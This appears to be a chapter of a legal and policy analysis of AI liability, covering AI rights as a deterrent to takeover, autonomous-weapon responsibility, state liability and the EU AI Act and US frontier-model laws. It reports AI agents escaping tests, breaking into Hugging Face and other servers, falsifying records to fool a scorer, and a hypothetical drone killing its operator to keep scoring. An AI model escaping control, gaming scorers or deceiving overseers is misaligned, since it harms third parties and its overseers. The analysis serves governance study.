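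Trade is safer if nobody knows which round will be the last, and Salib and Goldstein say that their result requires a game with no fixed end. But trade must also be likely to last long enough. If d is the chance, after each deal, that another will follow, all the deals together are worth 3 ÷ (1 − d) on average, which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At one deal a day, trade beats an attack only if the chance of trade ending within a year is below about 20 per cent.

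Salib and Goldstein leave out this kind of discounting, writing that it would generally just mean more rounds were needed. That is wrong when d is below the threshold. If d is 0.999, all future trade is worth 3,000, and no number of extra rounds will raise it to 5,000. AI companies often replace a model within a year or two, so a system might well doubt that anyone would go on trading with it. But if each deal were worth 30 instead of 3, trade could be worth more than an attack even if it was likely to end within the year. The model shows that trade could keep the peace, but its payoffs are invented, so it is little help in judging how likely that is.

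It also assumes that the AI system calculates correctly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face miscalculated, since they could have passed their test without the attack. Property rights would probably not have stopped them, because they were pursuing a good score and had no use for money.

### A much stronger AI system

Salib and Goldstein concede that a strong enough AI system would have no reason to trade, but they expect that point to come later than most people think because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if its own robots were better at it, because controlling the robots would take chips away from other work.

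The argument fails if the system is short of something people also need. Salib and Goldstein give energy as an example, and say the system would then do best to seize the power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage means people could sell their work at some price, but that price might be too low to live on. The system might also gain more by taking people's land and power stations than by buying their labour.

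Their other reply is that war destroys resources. Suppose it would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each side then expects 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, so both would do better under any settlement that gives each of them more than that. People could deliberately increase the losses from war, for instance with a device that would wreck the most advanced chip factories if an AI system took over.

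The same calculation leaves humanity with much less if the AI system is far stronger. With a 95 per cent chance of winning, the system would expect to get 76 per cent of all resources from a war, so it would reject any peace deal that gave it less. Peace would still be possible, but humanity would keep at most 24 per cent. A device that automatically destroys chip factories could also go off by mistake, much as a false Soviet missile warning in 1983 nearly led to a real launch.

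### Whether rights would arm the machine

An AI system that can earn money can also buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein recognize this risk and suggest that rights could come with duties. The law could forbid an AI system to buy weapons or to improve itself without human oversight, and could require it to report what it uses its computing power for. Fines can deter a system once it has property and a future to lose. Because a breach might not have harmed anyone yet, the fines would have to reflect how much it had helped the system gain power. Salib and Goldstein also think rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement would probably make people less safe.

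They also argue that rights could hardly make conflict more likely. Very weak systems could not do much with the money, very strong ones would win regardless, and those in between would attack anyway if they had no rights. At worst, rights would postpone the conflict, although they admit that a system that used the delay to grow stronger would be harder to defeat.

This argument relies heavily on the claim that systems in the middle group would otherwise attack. The model makes conflict practically certain because of the payoffs Salib and Goldstein chose. If the real chance that such a system would attack without rights were 5 per cent, giving it money and legal protection could easily raise that chance. They also set aside the option of not building such systems, which they say might be wise if it were feasible.

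Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. Granting rights to systems still too weak to demand them would require a sacrifice from humans, so it would be a convincing sign that humans meant to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein answer the worry that nobody could take the rights back by arguing that people would quickly unite to do so if an AI system tried to seize power.

They are probably right about that, but it weakens the promise the scheme depends on. The model treats all AI systems as a single player, but in practice there would be many, from rival makers. If people revoked every system's rights after one of them attacked, a system that had kept all its contracts could still lose everything. That risk might lead it to strike first after all.

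## Armed robots and the responsibility of states

Most of the machines discussed so far were used for peaceful work, such as delivering food or moving crates, but armies also buy machines designed to kill. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, courts often refuse to hear claims about battle, and the user of the weapon is usually a state, all of which affects who is responsible when such a machine kills the wrong people.

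An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### How autonomous today's weapons are

Some weapons have nearly met that definition for decades. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, because sailors would react too slowly. It is unlikely to fire on civilians on land, because it is bolted to a ship and targets fast objects in the air.

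Drones are harder to classify, and news reports often treat all of them as autonomous. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) begins with the spread of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and elsewhere, but people could have flown most of the drones in the attacks it describes. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Ukraine was not yet using fully autonomous weapons in combat. Typically, a pilot chose the target and software steered the drone over the last stretch, where jamming might cut the radio link.

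AFP reported in September 2026 that countries were already using weapons capable of selecting and attacking targets on their own (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)), though this does not show how often the weapons are used that way. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that one had killed anybody that way.

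Human approval may also mean little. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its software classified the jet as a missile. Soldiers decided to fire, but they had about a minute and had learned to trust the system. Ten days later a Patriot killed an American navy pilot.

### Sparrow's argument about blame

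*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes the best-known argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI system that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

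Sparrow does not think it is fair to blame the programmers. They set out to build a system that makes its own choices, and if they warned the army that the system might choose badly, the army accepted that risk. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander sent the weapon on the mission but didn't order it to massacre anyone. Commanders who use artillery accept the risk that it will miss, but a shell doesn't select its own target. Sparrow argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it.

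Sparrow thinks the machine can't be held responsible either, because we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and punishment requires the ability to suffer. The weapon therefore resembles a child soldier, who can cause a death without being morally responsible for it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons at all would be unethical, because a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

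The argument does not apply to a drone that steers itself to a target a soldier has chosen. It also depends on a demanding view of just war. Soldiers have always killed people by accident, for example when a shell's fuse fails, and few people think one blameless accident makes a war unjust. Sparrow's case is more troubling because the weapon kills for a reason, but he needs to explain why that difference matters so much if nobody intended the deaths.

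### Replies to Sparrow

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that a weapon that makes genuine decisions is responsible for them, and that if it does not really decide, the people behind it are responsible. These do not seem to be the only options, since a four-year-old makes genuine decisions but is not held criminally responsible for them.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke relies on the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people at different levels. A general may have approved the weapon for use near civilians, a colonel may have chosen the area, and a captain may have ignored a warning light. This describes well how most real failures would happen. But if everyone did their job properly and the weapon still bombed the prisoners, there would be no fault to divide among them.

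In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that someone of high rank could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. The volunteer could hardly complain of unfairness, and a general who had to sign such a promise would probably demand more tests first. The promise would work well enough as grounds for a resignation or public apology, but it is less suitable as grounds for imprisonment, because a criminal court would be punishing someone for a massacre they neither wanted nor could have prevented.

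Some philosophers would punish the machine, as the title of The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests, but this has the same problems as Hallevy's proposal to sentence robots. Sparrow has since taken a more favourable view of autonomous targeting, arguing in *Robots and respect* (2016) that there is an ethical case for it in some circumstances, though he still opposes autonomous weapons more generally.

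### What a commander has to know

Under the military doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who gave no criminal order is still guilty of crimes by troops under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. An American military commission applied an early version to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had murdered civilians in Manila, and he was hanged in 1946. The words "should have known" come from the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined.

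In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulation in which a drone killed its operator. He later said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. In the scenario, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and it killed the operator after the operator vetoed a strike. When its trainers penalised it for the killing, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's commands.

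Suppose a real drone did this and then bombed a clinic that its operator had ordered it to spare. This would be overreach, since the drone would still be operating to earn the points its makers had set as its goal.

The operator's death would generally not be a war crime, because the law of war mainly protects enemies and civilians rather than an army's own personnel. A court martial could still try the commander for dereliction of duty or manslaughter if the commander had been careless enough.

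A person who deliberately bombed the clinic would commit a war crime. But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone without a guilty mind has probably not committed one. Nor did the operator, who had forbidden the strike. The commander also lacked the required knowledge. *If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?* points out that it is hard to blame a commander who did not order an atrocity, did not know of it and could not feasibly have foreseen it.

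The result changes if the drone had destroyed a tower in an exercise the week before and the commander had read the report. A prosecutor might then not need to rely on command responsibility. The law of war forbids attacks with weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military target, and a commander who knowingly launches such an attack near a clinic may be personally guilty of that violation. But if the manufacturer had seen the problem and told nobody, the person who knew about it would be outside the chain of command.

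IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the lawyer Neha Jain's survey of other doctrines that might cover a commander who authorises such a weapon. One is the innocent-agent rule, on which Hallevy based his first model. Under this rule, a commander who wanted the clinic destroyed would be liable, but one who had tried to protect it would not.

### Why victims rarely win damages from armies

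If nobody is guilty of a crime, the families of people killed by an armed robot may still seek compensation, but it may be harder to get than after an accident with a delivery robot, because armies and their suppliers have legal protections that companies such as Starship Technologies do not.

A state can usually be sued in its own courts only as far as it allows. A 1946 statute allows many negligence claims against the United States, but excludes those arising from combat in wartime and those arising in a foreign country. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court also barred members of the armed forces from suing the government over injuries connected with their service. The family of the drone's operator would therefore probably receive military benefits but no damages.

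Victims are unlikely to succeed in suing a foreign state in their own courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, ruled that Italy had broken international law by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. States are immune from claims in other countries' courts over what their armed forces do in an armed conflict, even when the acts are plainly criminal.

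Suing the manufacturer can also be difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a marine who drowned because he could not get out of a crashed helicopter, the Supreme Court gave military suppliers a defence. A supplier escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

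A weapon that learns fits this defence badly. If the army specified only that the drone should destroy missile sites, and training led it to attack towers, the army never approved the part of the design that killed people. A supplier that had hidden bad test results would lose the defence too. The supplier might still win on other grounds, based on a case from the Iran–Iraq war.

In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed both claims. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force, and that it would make little sense to impose that duty on the supplier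 instead.

These rules make some sense for a captain under attack, who should not be thinking about lawsuits, but they are harder to justify for a programmer who has months to test a weapon in peacetime. As a result, liability gives makers the least reason to be careful in one of the most dangerous uses of AI.

### When one state answers to another

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the relatives of the 248 Iranians who had died, without admitting legal responsibility.

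A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and courts generally accept it. A state could therefore hardly excuse itself by saying that its drone had ignored a veto, because a soldier launched the drone and the launch is an act of the state. This answers part of Sparrow's worry, because a state can owe compensation even if no individual deserves blame.

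A state is responsible for harm done by an armed robot only if the state broke an international obligation. In its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law, including the law of war, applies to these weapons. The law of war doesn't forbid every civilian death. If a commander took all feasible precautions and a drone bombed a clinic because of a fault nobody could have discovered, the attacking state may have broken no rule and may owe nothing.

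By contrast, a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do, but it must take reasonable care to stop them from causing serious harm abroad. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to compensate the United States because fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms in Washington State. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged two British warships. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

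To hold the United States responsible for OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, Australia would need evidence that the United States knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps. It would also have to show serious harm, and the breach did little damage. A similar attack on a hospital in 2027 would give Australia a much better case, since no government can now claim to be unaware that AI agents escape from tests. But Australia might still have no court to hear the case, because the International Court of Justice needs the consent of both states, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s.

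### The rule for falling satellites

States have agreed to pay for damage done by one kind of machine even when they were not at fault. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For a collision in space, the claimant must prove fault, presumably because both sides chose to take part in a risky activity.

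A launching state is one that launches the object or arranges the launch, or whose territory or facility is used for it. If several states qualify, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. The rule also covers private launches, so the American government is liable for damage in Mexico from a SpaceX launch. The government passes on some of the cost by requiring launch companies to carry up to $500 million of insurance.

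The convention has produced one well-known claim. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet spy satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Nobody was hurt. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up, claimed about 6 million, and in 1981 accepted 3 million from the Soviet Union, which did not admit liability.

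Canada recovered about a fifth of what it had spent, although there was no doubt whose satellite it was and no need to prove fault. One difficulty was that the convention defines damage as death, injury or harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, and it is debatable whether the cost of searching empty tundra for debris counts. The convention provides for a claims commission if the two governments cannot agree, but the commission's decision is binding only if both accepted that beforehand.

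### A satellite rule for AI

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California, copies itself to servers in Ireland and shuts down a hospital in Norway, where three patients die. Under present law, Norway would have to show that the United States or Ireland had failed to take reasonable care. Under a rule like the one for satellites, Norway would only have to show where the agent came from. The American government would pay and could then recover the money from the company. This liability would give the government a reason to find out what its AI companies were testing.

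Tracing the agent could be difficult. Governments can track a satellite from launch to crash, and satellites are few enough to register. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Another company, or a government that expected to pay compensation, might have stayed silent.

It is also unclear which state would count as the launching state. One company may train a model in Texas, another may adapt it in France, and a user in Brazil may run it on a server in Singapore. The convention would make every state involved liable for all the damage, which would be harsh on Singapore, which only hosted the server. Holding only the state where the developer trained the model liable would be simpler, but if anyone can download the model's weights, that state might face claims for decades over what strangers did with it. An exception for deliberate misuse would help,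 but it would bring back the disputes about what caused the harm that the rule was supposed to avoid.

A narrow version might work. It could cover death, injury and physical damage that the most capable models cause in peacetime, while they are under their developer's control or after they escape it. That would leave out stolen data and most weapons but include the Norwegian hospital. The greater obstacle is political. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, would be accepting a risk whose cost nobody can estimate, whereas the two main space powers in 1972 accepted liability for accidents that seemed likely to be rare and fairly cheap.

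### The weapons talks at the end of 2026

States have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In 2023 states asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text that defines the weapons.

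The parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, but did not agree to. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the text omits the word "negotiate" and that Russia insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The states will decide only at the end whether the instrument will be binding.

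JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Lex International, a foundation that funds work on the issue, counted India among the main opponents of negotiations in September. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

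China's position is harder to classify. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only lethal weapons with several features at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch and that they could learn beyond what people expected. This definition describes almost exactly the kind of weapon that might turn on its own side. No sensible army would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

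Switzerland, which presided over the November meeting, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss description is defensible given the consensus rule, but every opponent will still have the same veto in 2028 under the new mandate.

Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2023, the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, and the Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. The Assembly adopted another resolution in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly), and 163 states backed the 2026 resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These resolutions are not binding. The United States and Russia also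 opposed two related resolutions on military AI in November 2025, one of them about nuclear command systems (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write one among themselves. Norway began such a process for cluster bombs in Oslo in 2007. It produced a ban the following year, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Rauf thinks a similar move on autonomous weapons depends on how the next two years go.

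A treaty would matter for liability even if it contained no rules on compensation. At present, a state whose drone bombs a clinic can argue that it took every feasible precaution and so broke no rule. If the state had promised in a treaty never to use a weapon that its soldiers could not stop, launching one would be a breach regardless of the precautions it took. A state that had not joined the treaty could still make that argument.

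## Rules that apply before harm is done

A maker can break preventive rules for civilian machines before anyone is hurt, as with a treaty against unstoppable weapons. Lawyers who expect liability to fail in extreme cases want such rules, but whether the rules would work better than lawsuits depends on the machine.

### When regulation works better than lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better for activities that makers understand better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the makers. It also costs money mainly after accidents, while a state pays its inspectors every year. Regulation works better when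 injurers couldn't pay for the harm or could expect to escape a lawsuit.

| | Household robot | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The maker, though officials know the common hazards | The developer, though it may not know much |
| Could the maker pay? | Usually, with insurance | Not for a catastrophe |
| Would victims sue? | Usually, because they know whose robot hit them | Perhaps not, because they may never trace the agent |
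| What does each system cost to run? | Lawsuits are fairly rare, but there are many makers to inspect | There are few developers to supervise |

Liability can be the main way to control the risk from the robot, although a software fault shared by a million robots could cost more than their maker could pay. For the frontier model, three of the four answers favour regulation. For example, two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered could not have sued because they had not noticed the intrusion.

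The best reason to rely on liability is still that the developer of a frontier model knows more about the model than any official does. But the developer has little financial reason to use that knowledge to prevent a loss it could never pay for.

Suppose that supervising one developer costs $20 million a year, and that the developer's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so supervision is worth its cost if it removes at least 2 per cent of the risk. Officials may not know enough to achieve that reduction.

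A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984), concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally best. Suppose a stop button costs €100 per robot and prevents €500 of injuries. A sensor costs €200 and prevents €400 of injuries in homes with small children but only €20 elsewhere. If one robot in ten goes to a home with small children, the sensor prevents €58 of injuries on average, so an official who cannot tell the homes apart will require only the button. Without that requirement, a maker so poor that it would pay only a tenth of any damages would leave out the button, because the button would save it only €50 in damages. A rich maker that sells to families with small children will add the sensor without being required to, because it would otherwise expect to pay for the injuries.

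### What officials would have to know

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung described liability as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should have a larger role because it deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. In Weil's view, a developer that expects to pay will look for precautions that no official has thought of.

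Officials could easily require the wrong precaution. A rule written in 2025 might have allowed a test environment whose only outside connection was a server for downloading software packages. OpenAI's agents escaped through such a connection. Officials can also be slow to drop a rule that no longer helps.

But officials need much less knowledge to write some rules than others. They can require an off switch, or require developers to report an escape, without understanding a robot's neural network. If officials know too little, requiring developers to report incidents would help inform them.

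Rules also help companies that want to be careful but fear falling behind rivals. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Public support for a pause is easy to give, so it doesn't settle Radutniy's doubt that corporations would give up an advantage. It does suggest that some developers would accept a limit that also bound their competitors.

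### Emergency stops and machines that learn

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution came with a model licence for robot designers, which called for "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". The licence was part of a voluntary code, but EU law already required an emergency stop on most machinery, including factory robots.

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the older directive. It still requires machines to have an emergency stop that is available and working at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. There are exceptions, for example where a stop button would not reduce the danger. A shutdown mechanism that a robot's own software could disable would hardly meet this standard, so the robot dog in Palisade's experiment would need a switch that cuts the power to its motors directly.

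The regulation also has rules for machines that keep learning, which it describes as having "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. Safety software must allow data about its decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year so that the authorities can check it. If a safety function relies on this kind of machine learning, an independent body must assess it before the maker can sell the machine.

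These rules fit the imaginary warehouse robot that wrecks the control room quite well. The control room is outside its movement space, so its maker would have broken the law by selling a robot that could decide to go there. The rules fit less well for the robot that learns to push people, because it pushes them in the kitchen where it is meant to work, while doing the washing-up it is meant to do. The maker must assess the hazards of learning, but only those it can foresee as part of the "intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour, and nobody intended the pushing. A general duty to protect people from moving parts might still cover the pushing.

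The regulation may not even cover that household robot. It excludes many electrical household appliances because other EU safety laws cover them. It also excludes weapons, most road vehicles and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

### The EU AI Act and the largest models

An emergency stop is of little use against an AI agent that can copy itself to other computers. The EU's AI Act takes a different approach to the models behind such agents. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", generally models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must:

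- evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using them;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the models and the computers they run on against attack.

The Act's recitals mention problems of control among these risks. The code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed explicitly requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

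These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and require safety measures. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

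A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, including some that keep regulated products safe. Human supervisors must be able to interrupt such a system with a "stop" button or something similar, which is the legal requirement closest to Parliament's kill switch. Companies were due to comply with most of these duties from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028, both more than a decade after Parliament asked for a kill switch.

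### Models that nobody has released

People disagree about whether the AI Act covers the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI never intended to release its research model. Another article of the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service.

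The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The Act's text gives this view some support, since the duty to reduce systemic risk covers risks from a model's development. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market.

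Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. A recital supports this view. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market even if the provider uses it only internally, unless that use is inessential to the provider's products and affects nobody's rights. A model that writes much of a company's commercial software might therefore count, while one that the company was only testing for dangerous abilities might not.

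The Commission has an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when OpenAI tested it. But nearly all the agents that joined the attack ran on the research model, which was never on the market, so the Commission could not use its power to withdraw a model from the market. The power to require safety measures would be more useful, if it applies.

The exemption makes sense for a prototype that cannot affect anyone outside the laboratory. But if a model can break out, the exemption means that regulation is lightest during the tests in which the developer has removed the most safeguards. A court could reasonably decide either way whether the Act exempts such tests, so it would be better for the legislature to say that the exemption ends when a test puts people outside the laboratory at risk.

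### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or done what the law calls "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This last condition is close to what Delvaux warned of in 2016.

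The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally, and to follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The law does not require officials to approve the plan or allow them to order a developer to stop a test. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's reported valuation in May.

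New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and now closely follows California's law. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

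The California and New York laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", as does Illinois's SB 315. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the short deadlines. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that definition to the Hugging Face breach. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. If an agent evaded its developer and copied itself onto a thousand foreign servers without hurting anyone, this would not count as a reportable loss of control.

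The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. The later finding that some agents falsified records makes deception easier to establish, although they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. The increase in catastrophic risk is still hard to prove. A developer would need to investigate thoroughly to know whether it had to report, even though the report is supposed to start the investigation.

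Officials may learn little even from a reportable incident, since the laws require little more than the date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything unexpected that shows dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, and would let agencies demand details. To limit the burden, they would allow longer deadlines for less urgent cases and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. This seems a reasonable trade-off, because a few unnecessary reports would do much less harm than missing an important one.

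### How the authorities responded

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In October it sent each company a demand more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

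The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. This power fits cases where a company promised careful testing and didn't deliver it, but it is an awkward way to deal with an agent that breaks into the servers of a company that never bought anything from the agent's maker. The FTC usually cannot use this power to fine a company for a first violation. It can order the company to change its practices and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

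The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson helps to lead, announced in October that all AI companies must immediately report and correct incidents. It is unclear what makes this binding. Fischer and Presta found in late November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report escapes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies have also signed an accord with the White House that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. The AI Kill Switch Act, still a bill in Congress, would require companies to be able to shut down advanced models.

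European officials had a reporting law but disagreed with companies about what it covered. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. It filed no report about an earlier incident at RubyGems, an online software registry, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May. They said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

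The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta doubt that it covers even the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents but aren't binding. To make reporting less frightening, the Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

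OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. If the Commission opens investigations, the companies will probably rely on the research exemption, and the EU's courts may eventually have to decide how far that exemption reaches.

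Australia had fewer rules to apply. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead of new compulsory safeguards for AI. After the Medicare breach, the government announced the inquiry that will consider criminal charges, and Information Age reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown on AI. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

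### Whether the rules would have prevented the incidents

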